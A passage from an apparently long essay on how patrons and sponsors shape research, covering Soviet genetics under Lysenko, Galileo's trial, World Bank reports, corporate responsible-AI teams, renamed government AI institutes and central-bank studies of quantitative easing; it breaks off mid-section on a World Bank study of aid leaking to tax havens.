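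Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and the president of the Academy of Sciences, protected some of his staff by giving in publicly. He declared that Lysenko was right and promised to eliminate the opposing school, although Lysenko's rise had already led to the arrest of Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* explains that in return the authorities let him carry out the purge himself, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". His compromise also lent the Academy's authority to a false theory.

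The nuclear physicists could do more because the government needed their bombs and reactors. Even they had to be careful. Khrushchev reprimanded Igor Kurchatov, the leading nuclear physicist, for interfering in biology. Mokulsky, who worked in the group they sheltered, describes how Kurchatov and his colleague Anatoly Alexandrov avoided a direct fight by drafting a government decision in 1958 on biology "related to problems of nuclear engineering". This allowed Kurchatov's Institute of Atomic Energy to set up a Radiobiological Department with two buildings. Only one of its laboratory heads was a radiobiologist, and the others included the geneticists Sos Alikhanyan and Roman Khesin.

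The department belonged to the secret ministry that ran the nuclear programme, and the minister supported it on the physicists' advice. The department's official subject gave Lysenko's supporters less to object to. The Academy used the same trick in 1959, when it called its new centre for molecular biology the Institute of Radiation and Physicochemical Biology. But in Siberia the Academy opened an institute with genetics in its name, and Khrushchev went there and removed its director, Nikolai Dubinin. The name may not have been the only reason, since Dubinin was already a well-known opponent of Lysenko.

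In return for this shelter, the geneticists made themselves useful to their hosts. Alexandrov worried that they would "plunge into pure science", so he insisted on practical work, including breeding industrial microbes and producing radioactively labelled compounds for research and medicine. The ministry was wary of the department and reluctant to give it foreign currency for instruments and chemicals. In 1965 and 1966, after Lysenko had lost his power, some people inside the department tried to turn it away from molecular biology, but Alexandrov stopped them. Mokulsky thinks the department would soon have closed without Alexandrov's support.

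Kurchatov died in 1960. The department survived because Alexandrov, who succeeded him as head of the institute, had helped create the department and was just as committed to it. It then needed a way to outlast Alexandrov. In the 1970s he asked the government to turn it into an independent institute under the Academy, which required approval from as many as 14 agencies. None wanted to refuse such an important man outright, but the government rejected the plan in October 1975. The next day, the group learned that Alexandrov was about to become president of the Academy.

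In June 1977 the ministry and the Academy signed a joint decision to create the Institute of Molecular Genetics. The decision gave the institute its two buildings and the right to use the atomic institute's clinic, canteen, workshops and computers. The atomic institute later tried to take the buildings back, but the written agreement prevented it. Alexandrov had needed a well-timed promotion to achieve this, but the geneticists at last had protection that did not depend on his being there.

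Mokulsky admired Alexandrov and probably gives him as much credit as the facts allow. *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, a more detached history, confirms that Alikhanyan ran a laboratory at Kurchatov's institute after 1958. But it also says that he and others had continued working on the genetics of microbes and viruses elsewhere during the 1950s. Some of the resistance they met came from older beliefs among microbiologists, unrelated to Lysenko. Soviet genetics might therefore have recovered without the physicists, although Alikhanyan and his colleagues would have had a harder time.

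### Galileo's two patrons

Genetics posed no threat to nuclear physics, so Kurchatov and Alexandrov could defend the geneticists without damaging their own work. Galileo's patron was much more exposed.

In 1610 Galileo named four moons of Jupiter after the Medici, the rulers of Florence, and Grand Duke Cosimo II made him court mathematician and philosopher. He got a good salary and did not have to teach. The title of philosopher also mattered because mathematicians had less standing to say how the world worked, and Galileo wanted to argue that the Earth really moved around the Sun. In *Galileo, Courtier*, Biagioli argues that Galileo's position at court influenced his questions, his methods and even his conclusions.

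But the grand dukes had no authority over the Catholic Church, which forbade Galileo to teach the Earth's motion in 1616. When the Inquisition later summoned him to Rome for trial, Cosimo's son could offer him little more than a carriage and the help of the Tuscan embassy.

Galileo also had a patron in Rome. Maffeo Barberini, who admired him, became Pope Urban VIII in 1623 and allowed him to write about the motion of the Earth as long as he treated it as a hypothesis. Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 argued for the Earth's motion much more strongly than that, and gave one of the pope's favourite arguments to Simplicio, the character who loses most of the debates. In 1633 the Inquisition made Galileo renounce the theory and sentenced him to imprisonment, which became house arrest.

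Biagioli interprets the trial as the fall of a favourite, a regular event at Renaissance courts. As the SHiPS Resource Center's *The Trial of Galileo* summarises his view, a prince would occasionally show his absolute power by banishing one of his closest courtiers, though he could not do so arbitrarily. Urban had reason to want such a display. Cardinals allied with Spain were accusing him of being too soft on Protestants, and the SHiPS Resource Center describes him as politically vulnerable in 1632 and 1633. He also dismissed Giovanni Ciampoli, a secretary who had helped Galileo get permission to print the book. The fall of two favourites at about the same time supports Biagioli's view, but one would also expect it if Urban simply thought both men had deceived him.

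Some historians dispute this interpretation. Michael Shank, in his long review *Galileo's Day in Court* (1994), objected to how Biagioli used his sources and argued that they did not support his larger claims. Reviews in History's *The Roman Inquisition* also notes that there were two sets of proceedings and that the first began in 1615, eight years before Urban became pope. The fall of Urban's favourite therefore cannot explain why the Church first objected to the idea of a moving Earth. The *Dialogue* also gave the Inquisition separate grounds for a charge, because the Church had told Galileo in 1616 to give up the theory. Biagioli's account seems to explain Urban's personal anger and the timing of the trial better than it explains the charge.

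Urban's friendship probably made Galileo bolder. He might not have risked such a book under a pope he did not know. When the book embarrassed Urban himself, no one in Rome had enough power to protect Galileo from the pope.

### After the sponsor goes

Pope Urban VIII stayed in office and turned against Galileo, whom he had encouraged. More often a sponsor leaves, as the chief scientist who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team did in 2024. In 2000, a World Bank report lost its main backer when it was already in draft.

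Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's chief economist, had brought in Ravi Kanbur of Cornell University to direct its *World Development Report* on poverty. Stiglitz had publicly criticised policies favoured by the US Treasury, and left around the end of 1999. In January 2000 Kanbur's team put a draft online for comment. It treated the power and security of poor people as at least as important as economic growth. Critics inside and outside the Bank wanted more about growth and free markets, and Kanbur resigned a few months later rather than make the changes.

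Press reports and critics of the Bank blamed pressure from the US Treasury. The Bank denied this and said that the report's main message would survive. The published version kept Kanbur's three themes but changed their order. The draft had begun with empowerment, whereas the final report began with opportunity, the theme closest to growth. The Bank could fairly call this a change of emphasis, but people had been arguing about the emphasis. Nobody can say whether Stiglitz would have prevented the change, because he had made powerful enemies and his support might have made the draft an even bigger target.

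Cases like this cannot show how much a sponsor's departure matters in general, because sponsors often leave over the same disputes that threaten the research. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, avoids this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It compares their co-authors with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover.

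The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics. Working in the same place or being personally close to the scientist mattered less. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt co-authors more than losing any favours, so the 5–8% drop only partly reflects lost sponsorship.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole fields instead of individual co-authors. They compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. Collaborators of the dead scientists published less in these fields, but people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

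The eminent scientists had seldom kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a famous leader, which resembles self-censorship inside an organisation. Fewer newcomers arrived when the dead scientist's close collaborators still had influence over funding or publication, so a leader's allies could go on discouraging rivals after the leader had gone.

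Both studies are about academic fields, not employers. A professor whose famous co-author dies still has her job, her laboratory and her right to publish. A research team inside a company could lose all three when its sponsor leaves, so the 5–8% drop may greatly understate the effect there. The more hopeful result may not apply to companies at all. Anyone with a grant can enter an academic field once its leader has gone, but a newcomer who wants to study a company's internal data needs permission from whoever replaced the sponsor.

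## What does protection cost in framing and choice of topic?

The Soviet geneticists who took shelter in an atomic energy institute kept their laboratories, but they had to call their subject radiobiology and breed industrial microbes for their hosts. Research groups in companies and governments similarly describe their work in terms that a sponsor can defend to colleagues, and they drop subjects that no sponsor would defend. Describing the work differently may do little harm if the results stay the same, but when a group drops a subject, it produces no results on that subject.

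### Selling a concern to executives

In 1993 Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for what people do to draw executives' attention to an issue and influence how executives understand it. As Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management* explains, they were writing about middle managers, two or three levels below the chief executive, at the stage when an organisation is still deciding what its problems are. They offered propositions for others to test, not findings.

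*Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) examined 82 accounts of issue selling, which came from 42 managers at a non-profit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers' main choices were how to package the issue, whom to involve and when to raise it. Many concerns are probably never raised. *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) found that when managers decide whether to raise an issue at all, one of the things they mention most often is whether top management seems willing to listen.

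Suppose the nutrition unit of the invented food company wants executives to act on its blood-sugar study. It could tell them that the cereal harms children, but it might do better to say that parents are switching to brands with less sugar, bring the head of marketing along, and wait until the recipe is due for revision anyway. The executives would then be agreeing to stop parents from switching, which they could do by making the packaging look healthier. If sales recovered, the unit would have lost its argument for changing the recipe, although the children's blood sugar would be as high as before.

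### "A better product"

Technology companies employ people to look for unfairness and other harms in their AI systems, work they often call "responsible AI". Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about this work for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most had worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus.

One interviewee, a PhD student whom the paper calls Kate, had held ethics-related roles at several companies. She rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she thought the words were loaded. Instead, she told them she was there to help them make "a better product", which in her experience everyone could support.

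Most product teams were friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff often had to ask them to pay for work such as relabelling a faulty dataset. Resistance grew when a recommendation might delay a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team if it was getting in the way of someone's launch.

Researchers who made their case in business terms were also expected to support it with business evidence. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to help find proof that the platform was contributing to real-life harm. The proof had to convince managers that they would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by restraining it. He never saw any that met this standard, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to looking for it. Nobody had to prove that the product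 was harmless before keeping it, and even conclusive proof of serious harm would have fallen short if the harm cost the company nothing.

James had three bosses in his three-month internship. Companies reorganise often to adapt quickly, but he lost access to people who could have told him what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisation is especially hard on staff who rely on persuasion, because they have to win over each new manager.

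Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who took part refused to be recorded. The sample may contain too many frustrated people, who had more reason to talk, or too few, if the people with the worst stories had signed the strictest agreements. We cannot tell from this sample how common these experiences are. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, which suggests that ethics staff were not exaggerating their isolation.

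### What has become routine since then

Earlier practice depended even more on individuals. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies mostly reacted to outside pressure. The researchers compared the practitioners to "tempered radicals", a management research term for employees who change a company through small, persistent steps.

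*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the older ones, developers tended to test for unfairness only after a public incident or because one of them cared about it, and some discovered bias by chance. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and, in some companies, checks that begin while a team is still defining the problem. Some people's performance targets now include documentation. For one of the studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously.

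More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff still meet resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and their jobs remain insecure. Companies seem to have changed their procedures more than who makes the final decision.

The 120 papers are weaker evidence than they appear. Many probably drew on staff from the same few large companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. Interviews were the main method, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, although their conclusions are unflattering to the industry. The review barely covers generative AI and calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so its findings may not hold for safety teams there.

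### When reframing works, and what it leaves out

The case for reframing is strongest where a plainer argument would have failed. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people at 13 companies what had persuaded their employers to give responsible AI work more priority. Nearly all mentioned presenting it as useful to the business. One told a team that wanted as much data as possible that people would talk more to a system they understood, and so provide more data. Another found it easier to raise users' concerns after the company added user-centricity to its official values. A third persuaded teams to delay launches by a fixed number of weeks while they worked on problems. The teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end.

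The participant who promised more data said the team tried to be "a steering wheel" rather than "a gate". They admitted that such a team would never reach its radical goals, but thought the alternative was being ignored. That seems fair for most of these cases, although promising more data is an odd way to win support for transparency if one worry is how much data the company already collects.

Wang and colleagues asked about successes, so their study doesn't show how often reframing fails. Two of the three worked for a company in the responsible AI business. The team also wrote that their recommendations might be too accommodating to the world as it is.

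Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked more closely at what reframing leaves out. They interviewed 26 people at eight companies and found that three arguments persuaded product teams: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that it would end a public crisis. A company lawyer's opinion could override any number of unhappy executives. Successful efforts sometimes led to further work. For example, one engineer's work on sensitive content during periods such as elections and public unrest grew into a broader project that continued afterwards.

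Problems that did not fit any of the three arguments seldom got attention. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done on a problem if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would seriously hurt the product. Another interviewee's team moved to legal compliance and had less time to explain the company's systems to their users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because few users would see it.

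A business framing can also change what researchers measure. One social media team had no data on users' race or gender, so it tried to reduce differences between individual users' experiences, hoping that this would also reduce differences between groups. But reducing individual differences can widen the gap between groups. In an invented example, two groups each have one user whose experience scores 0 and one whose experience scores 10. After a change to the system, both users in one group score 6 and both in the other score 4. The standard deviation across individuals falls from 5 to 1, but the gap between the group averages rises from 0 to 2. The team chose its measure partly because it lacked data, but "a consistent experience for every user" is also the kind of goal that a product manager would welcome.

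Fitting in with the business did not make these teams secure. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams still depended on particular leaders for money and staff, and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interview. One said a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

### Who shaped the World Bank's study of East Asia?

A powerful patron may get researchers to take up a topic but not get the conclusion it hoped for. In the early 1990s Japan was the World Bank's second-largest shareholder. Its government had used industrial policy, which meant helping chosen industries to grow, and its aid programme supported similar methods elsewhere in Asia. The Bank favoured free markets and had criticised that aid programme. Japan offered to help pay for a study of why East Asian economies had grown so fast, and the Bank published it in 1993 as *The East Asian Miracle*.

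In *Japan, the World Bank, and the Art of Paradigm Maintenance* (1996), the political economist Robert Wade writes that Japan's money and standing put the question on the agenda, and that senior managers and internal reviewers then pulled the answer back towards what the World Bank already believed. He does not think the American government dictated the text. He puts more weight on the kind of economists the Bank hired, their professional norms, and its need to keep the confidence of the financial markets where it borrowed.

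Nancy Birdsall, then head of the Bank's research department, gives a more favourable account. Lawrence Summers, the chief economist, left in late 1992, and she had to defend the nearly finished book in internal review. In *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* (2025), Birdsall confirms that people inside the Bank resisted anything that looked like an endorsement of industrial policy for other developing countries. But she also says the book moved a long way towards Japan's position by acknowledging that governments had helped exporters with cheap credit and modest protection from imports.

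The book warned that few other countries had officials competent enough, or protected enough from lobbying, to copy these methods. Birdsall thinks this may simply have been true. She says it is hard to know whether the warning discouraged the Bank's staff from recommending industrial policy or only described limits they already understood.

Neither Wade nor Birdsall is neutral. Wade had already written a book crediting the state with much of East Asia's success, and Birdsall is listed as an author of the Bank's book, which Wade criticised. But both describe resistance inside the Bank, and their accounts suggest that Japan got less than it wanted. The Bank's book even judged the industrial policy of Japan's trade ministry largely ineffective. Japan could pay for the research, but the Bank's managers controlled the review. Birdsall recalls that people at the Bank then took free markets for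 granted, so the managers may not have needed to give many orders.

### Which safety subjects do AI companies publish on?

The World Bank at least published a book on the subject that made its managers uncomfortable. To see which subjects AI companies take up, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. About one in eight (1,178) dealt with safety or reliability.

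The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developers intend. Attention to problems that appear once a system is in use, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on AI in medicine and finance, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

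Several of these neglected subjects could expose a company to lawsuits or threaten the way it makes money. This fits the idea that researchers avoid findings a sponsor would not welcome, a worry also raised about OpenAI's economic research. But there are more innocent explanations. Companies can test models that nobody outside has seen, so it makes sense for them to specialise in that, while medical researchers may be better placed to study AI in hospitals. Alignment research can also embarrass a developer by showing that its own model deceives people. And a count of published papers misses research that a company kept to itself.

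Whatever the companies' reasons, university researchers will struggle to fill the gaps after release unless they can see what chatbots say to millions of customers.

### Two government institutes change their names

Government research groups can lose or gain topics when their political patrons change. Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

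Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. But the same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. The institute's research on losing control of AI continued even though its name no longer included "safety". In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offered about £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control.

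The American institute changed more. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. In March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

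The centre stayed inside NIST, remained the industry's contact for voluntary testing, and continued to evaluate risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre still studied bias, but the new administration was concerned with a different kind. That autumn the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

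Elected governments are entitled to set an agency's priorities, and neither name change is evidence that anyone suppressed a result. But the effect on which topics get studied can be much the same as in a company. Tests for weapons risks were easy to defend to both the old patrons and the new ones, but research on unfair treatment of particular groups was not, so a scientist who wanted to do it had good reason to look for work elsewhere.

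### When is reframing no longer a fair price?

People who reframe their work can reasonably argue that a finding that leads to change is worth more than one managers ignore. Suppose an ethics team finds ten problems in a product, four of which also drive customers away. If the team presents them all as ethical problems, managers fix one of those four. If it talks about product quality instead, they fix all four. Three more problems get fixed, and the other six are no worse than before, as long as the team still records and reports them.

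Now suppose that the following year the team saves time by looking only for problems that lose customers. Possibly without noticing, it has moved from choosing how to describe problems to choosing which ones to find. It again gets four repairs, and its record looks better than ever because managers act on everything it reports. But the other six problems no longer appear in any document, so a new manager would have no way to learn of them.

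It therefore matters whether a group would still report a serious harm if fixing it made the product less profitable. Kate's approach is harmless if she would. James's employer had ruled out such reports, because it counted evidence of harm only if it was also evidence of lost money. In the cereal example, the unit has given up too much for protection when executives change the box and the unit stops mentioning blood sugar.

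The report also has to keep the group's measurements under its new description. A report on "consistent user experience" is misleading if it replaces the gap between groups with an average. The people who might act on the finding must also be able to recognise it. A regulator looking for evidence of discrimination could easily overlook a paper on product quality.

The best evidence of dropped topics would come from comparing what a group's researchers proposed with what they eventually reported on, but organisations rarely publish the proposals.

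## Do findings drift towards the sponsor's view?

Prendergast's "yes men" model predicts that researchers' findings will drift towards their superiors' opinions. One way to test this is to compare central bank and university economists' answers to the same question. Central banks seldom reveal which studies they rejected, but they publish many that they approved, and university economists often study the same policies.

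### Fifty-four studies of one policy

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for quantitative easing (QE). In QE, a central bank buys large amounts of long-term bonds to encourage lending and spending when interest rates are already near zero. A central bank that studies its own QE is judging its own policy, much as a drug company judges its own product when it tests a drug.

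They gathered 54 studies by 116 authors on how QE and similar policies affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Two pairs of economists separately recorded the main estimate from each study and settled their disagreements. The peak effects in the table are averages of the largest rise in output or prices that each study attributed to QE.

| | Studies with a central-bank author | Studies with none |
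|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share with a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

When Fabo and colleagues scaled every programme to 1% of the country's GDP, studies with a central-bank author still reported an average peak effect on output of 0.28%, against 0.11% for the others, so programme size alone does not explain the difference. Central bankers also tended to report larger effects when they had no academic co-authors.

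The striking contrast between all and half comes from few studies. Many did not discuss significance, and the published totals imply that the academic figure of half is about five estimates out of ten.

Central bankers also described QE more favourably in their abstracts. Fabo and colleagues measured this by counting favourable adjectives such as "sizable" and unfavourable ones such as "negligible". The difference seemed to hold even for effects of the same size, although that result was less certain. They found no significant difference when they used two standard word lists. They reasonably argue that those lists do not suit economics (one treats "argument" as a negative word), but the list that did show a difference was one they wrote themselves.

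If researchers were protecting their own bosses' decisions, they should have been most enthusiastic about quantitative easing by their own bank. Fabo and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, but their test was weak because few studies covered more than one country.

### Larger effects and promotions

Fabo and colleagues tested whether central bankers with favourable results had better careers. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale and followed the bankers after their papers came out. Those who estimated an effect on output one standard deviation larger tended to gain about half a rank more, for example half the step from economist to senior economist.

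This result comes from only 33 cases, each one author of one paper. The author was promoted in 19 cases, demoted in four and stayed at the same level in ten. Fabo and colleagues left out people who had moved to universities or private firms, and people whose public CV showed no update within five years. When they included the people with no update, the link was no longer statistically significant. They say many of those CVs were probably out of date, which is reasonable, but the finding depends on whom they counted. They also found no significant link between promotions and estimated effects on inflation.

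Even a solid link would not prove that banks reward agreement. Papers with large effects might be easier to publish, and publications help careers, though the link remained when Fabo and colleagues accounted for publication. They could not rule out that economists loyal enough to slant a result also work harder and earn promotion through that effort.

According to *Fifty Shades of QE*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary for general readers, Fabo and colleagues had no evidence that a central bank had ever punished an economist for a finding. But a researcher who thinks punishment is possible may still write more cautiously. Sponsors also have their own careers to consider, and Fabo and colleagues suggest that a head of research may be reluctant to defend a subordinate's inconvenient result to the bank's board. The link between estimates and promotions was stronger among senior economists,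 who probably depend more on top management and know its opinions better.

### What managers do with a draft

In July 2020 Fabo and colleagues sent a survey to 54 heads of research at central banks. Twenty-four replied, from banks with more than 750 researchers between them. Management assigned topics directly "sometimes" in 50% of these banks and "often" in another 21%. Management always reviewed papers before release in 38% and often in another 21%. The head of research always had to approve release in 67%, and the bank's board took part at least sometimes in a third.

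Academics face almost none of this. Still, a manager who reviews a draft may only be correcting mistakes. The survey also grouped research directors and senior executives as "management", although the two are likely to have different concerns about a paper. The banks that replied overlapped only modestly with those whose economists wrote the QE studies.

The survey listed four reasons for refusing to release a paper: weak methods or data, results that were not robust or not significant, an uninteresting topic, and a lack of policy relevance. It had no question about whether banks refused papers that contradicted their policy, and few heads of research would have admitted to doing so. But 18 of the 24 said they at least sometimes rejected papers because the results were not robust or not significant. That may explain part of the gap between central bankers and academics, because a bank that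 turns down null results will publish mostly significant ones, whatever its leaders think of QE.

Central banks sometimes release research that embarrasses them, including this study. Two of its four authors worked for central banks, in Slovakia and at the European Central Bank (ECB), and both banks issued versions of it. The version that Fabo and colleagues circulated through the Slovak bank in October 2020 was subtitled *Conflicts of Interest in Economic Research*. By 2021 the subtitle was *Comparing findings of central bankers and academics*. The title pages don't show whether the change came from a manager, a journal's referees or the authors' own second thoughts.

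### The Bundesbank

Most explanations for the gap apply to every central bank. If central bankers report large effects because they understand QE better than academics do, economists at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, should report large effects too. If leaders' opinions are responsible, Bundesbank economists should report small effects, because the bank's leaders disliked QE. Axel Weber, a former president, and Jürgen Stark, a former vice-president, reportedly resigned from ECB positions in protest over QE, and Jens Weidmann, the president when Fabo and colleagues were writing, had also publicly opposed it.

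The Bundesbank is therefore the study's clearest test, and the result on output was what influence from above would produce. Bundesbank papers put the peak effect 0.88 percentage points below the academic average. Papers from other euro-area central banks put it 0.44 points above that average, and papers from central banks elsewhere put it 0.69 points above.

But the sample contains only four Bundesbank papers, and only two of them estimate an effect on output. Suppose, for illustration, that three in ten ordinary central-bank papers fall below the academic average. Two papers picked at random would then both fall below it 9% of the time. One team's unusual method could also move the Bundesbank's average a long way. Fabo and colleagues call the evidence statistically weak. They found that the difference between the Bundesbank and other euro-area banks was mostly significant by a standard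 calculation, but not by a method better suited to small samples.

For inflation, however, Bundesbank estimates were higher than academics' estimates. Fabo and colleagues say this is unsurprising. Germans objected to QE mainly because they feared it would redistribute money within the euro area, and many worried that it would raise prices too much, so a large effect on inflation would not have embarrassed the Bundesbank's leaders. This is plausible, but it means that a small effect on output and a large effect on inflation both count as agreement with the leaders. The test would be more convincing if someone had written down the leaders' views on output and inflation before looking at the papers.

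More Bundesbank papers would not show whether the bank's view influences its researchers' findings, because economists who doubt quantitative easing may prefer to work at a bank that shares their doubts, or may have formed those doubts at university. Comparing one bank's papers from before and after a president with different views took over would help, since many of the researchers would be the same.

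### Other explanations for the gap

Self-selection could also explain the gap between central bankers and academics in general. Someone who believes that central banks can steer the economy has a good reason to join one, and will then get comments on drafts from colleagues who believe it too. The gap could therefore arise without anyone having a bad incentive. Fabo and colleagues have no evidence for or against this explanation, but it seems to be the strongest alternative to influence from management.

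Fabo and colleagues tested the choice of model more thoroughly. Central bankers more often used simulations that start from assumptions about how households and firms behave, whereas academics more often estimated patterns in past data. After allowing for this, central bankers' results were still more favourable in all 36 main comparisons, and significantly so in 23, down from 25. Model choice is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Allowing for it may also hide some influence, because a researcher who wants a particular answer can pick a model that tends to give it.

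Better research at central banks also seems unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups published in journals of similar standing, and the gap hardly changed when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers or gave more weight to papers with more citations.

Journals prefer strong results to null ones, which should have raised academics' estimates and narrowed the gap. One central banker suggested to Fabo and colleagues that academics might instead want to make their names by announcing that vast spending had achieved nothing. Fabo and colleagues doubt this, because papers that found larger effects on output were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal. The gap also tended to be wider among senior authors, although young academics most need to make a name.

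None of this shows which group is closer to the truth. Fabo and colleagues accept that academics might be the ones who are wrong, and say their evidence for managers' influence is not causal.

### Do a few large estimates create the gap?

Weale and Wieladek (2022), two economists who had worked at the Bank of England, replied to the study in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. They reproduced its results from the same data, then pointed out that a few very large estimates strongly influenced the averages. If four papers put the effect of QE at 1% and a fifth put it at 6%, for example, the average would be 2%, but the middle estimate would be 1%.

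When Weale and Wieladek used methods that give less weight to extreme values, the gap in estimated effects shrank by more than half, and chance could explain the remaining gap in most comparisons. Central bankers' language was still more positive under every method Weale and Wieladek tried. They did not apply these methods to the career results.

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, answered that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output all had central-bank authors and appeared in respectable journals. One of the five was by Weale and Wieladek, who had disclosed that their work was in the sample. Fabo and colleagues also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates, from smallest to largest. Central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, but most of the differences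 were not statistically significant. The 151 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they all come from the same few dozen papers.

Both sides have a point. Weale and Wieladek's methods are more informative about the typical central-bank economist, who may be only slightly more favourable to QE than an academic, or no more favourable at all. But officials and newspapers do not quote the typical paper. Fabo and colleagues found that leaders of the world's main central banks had cited several of the high estimates in speeches. The public could get a slanted picture even if every economist reported honestly, because managers can choose which results to repeat.

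### House views at two international banks

*An Evaluation of World Bank Research, 1998–2005* (Banerjee, Deaton and colleagues, 2006) reports the findings of an outside panel chaired by Angus Deaton. Twenty-five evaluators reviewed nearly 200 research projects, and the panel interviewed current and former staff. It admired much of the work, but concluded that on globalisation, aid and poverty, the World Bank had given great prominence to research that favoured its positions and ignored research that did not.

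Some of this may have been incompetence. The panel suspected that managers did not always understand their researchers' statistics, and so trusted fragile results too much. But it also described pressure from above, quoting a 1997 article in which Nicholas Stern and Francisco Ferreira reported "considerable concern with what superiors will think of conclusions reached". The panel added that the superiors were sometimes under pressure too, from the World Bank's president among others, not to contradict the Bank's broad policy line.

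Stern and Ferreira gave the example of the 1980s debt crisis, when outside economists had turned against making developing countries repay everything they owed but the World Bank's research lagged behind. They suggested this was because the governments that were the Bank's major shareholders were worried about their own countries' banks. A head of research who wanted to protect a study of debt relief would have had to resist those governments as well as colleagues. The panel proposed an endowment for research to stop it from degenerating into advocacy.

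A decade later, managers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, commissioned a similar review. Allen, Bean and De Gregorio (2016), in *Independent Review of BIS Research*, surveyed readers of the bank's research and held about 40 meetings with staff. Eight of 41 written comments from central banks were complaints that research leaned towards a "house view", as were six of 22 from academics. Fewer than a quarter of the academics and private economists they approached replied, so the academics' comments may not be representative.

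Some staff likewise told the panel of implicit pressure to support the house view, which could affect the choice of projects and their design. One said that "the Annual Report is the theory on which our work is based". Researchers had also been wary of studying bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis unless management told them to, because only some of the central banks that owned the BIS supervised banks. The panel found this surprising, since the BIS had been willing to warn about rising debt when almost no other official institution did.

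The BIS's house view often contradicted its owners' policies, particularly in favouring higher interest rates to restrain credit booms. An institution can be independent of outside opinion and still make its own researchers conform. The panel recommended that managers reward work that challenged the house view, and suggested appointing a devil's advocate for some meetings.

BIS staff also mentioned a house view that policies such as QE bring diminishing returns. The BIS could therefore have served as a second test case alongside the Bundesbank, but Fabo and colleagues grouped its economists with those of other central banks when they compared institutions.

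### The World Bank's paper on aid and tax havens

Reviews and averages can show that findings tend to favour the sponsor, but they seldom show who stopped which research. A dispute at the World Bank in 2020 comes closer to showing this. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) examined 22 countries that depended heavily on aid. According to ProMarket's *The World Bank's Papergate*, the study found that when a country received World Bank money worth 1% of its GDP in a quarter, its deposits in tax havens rose by 3.4% compared with a country that received none. Deposits in other financial centres did not rise. The increase implied that about 7.5% of the aid leaked into tax havens.

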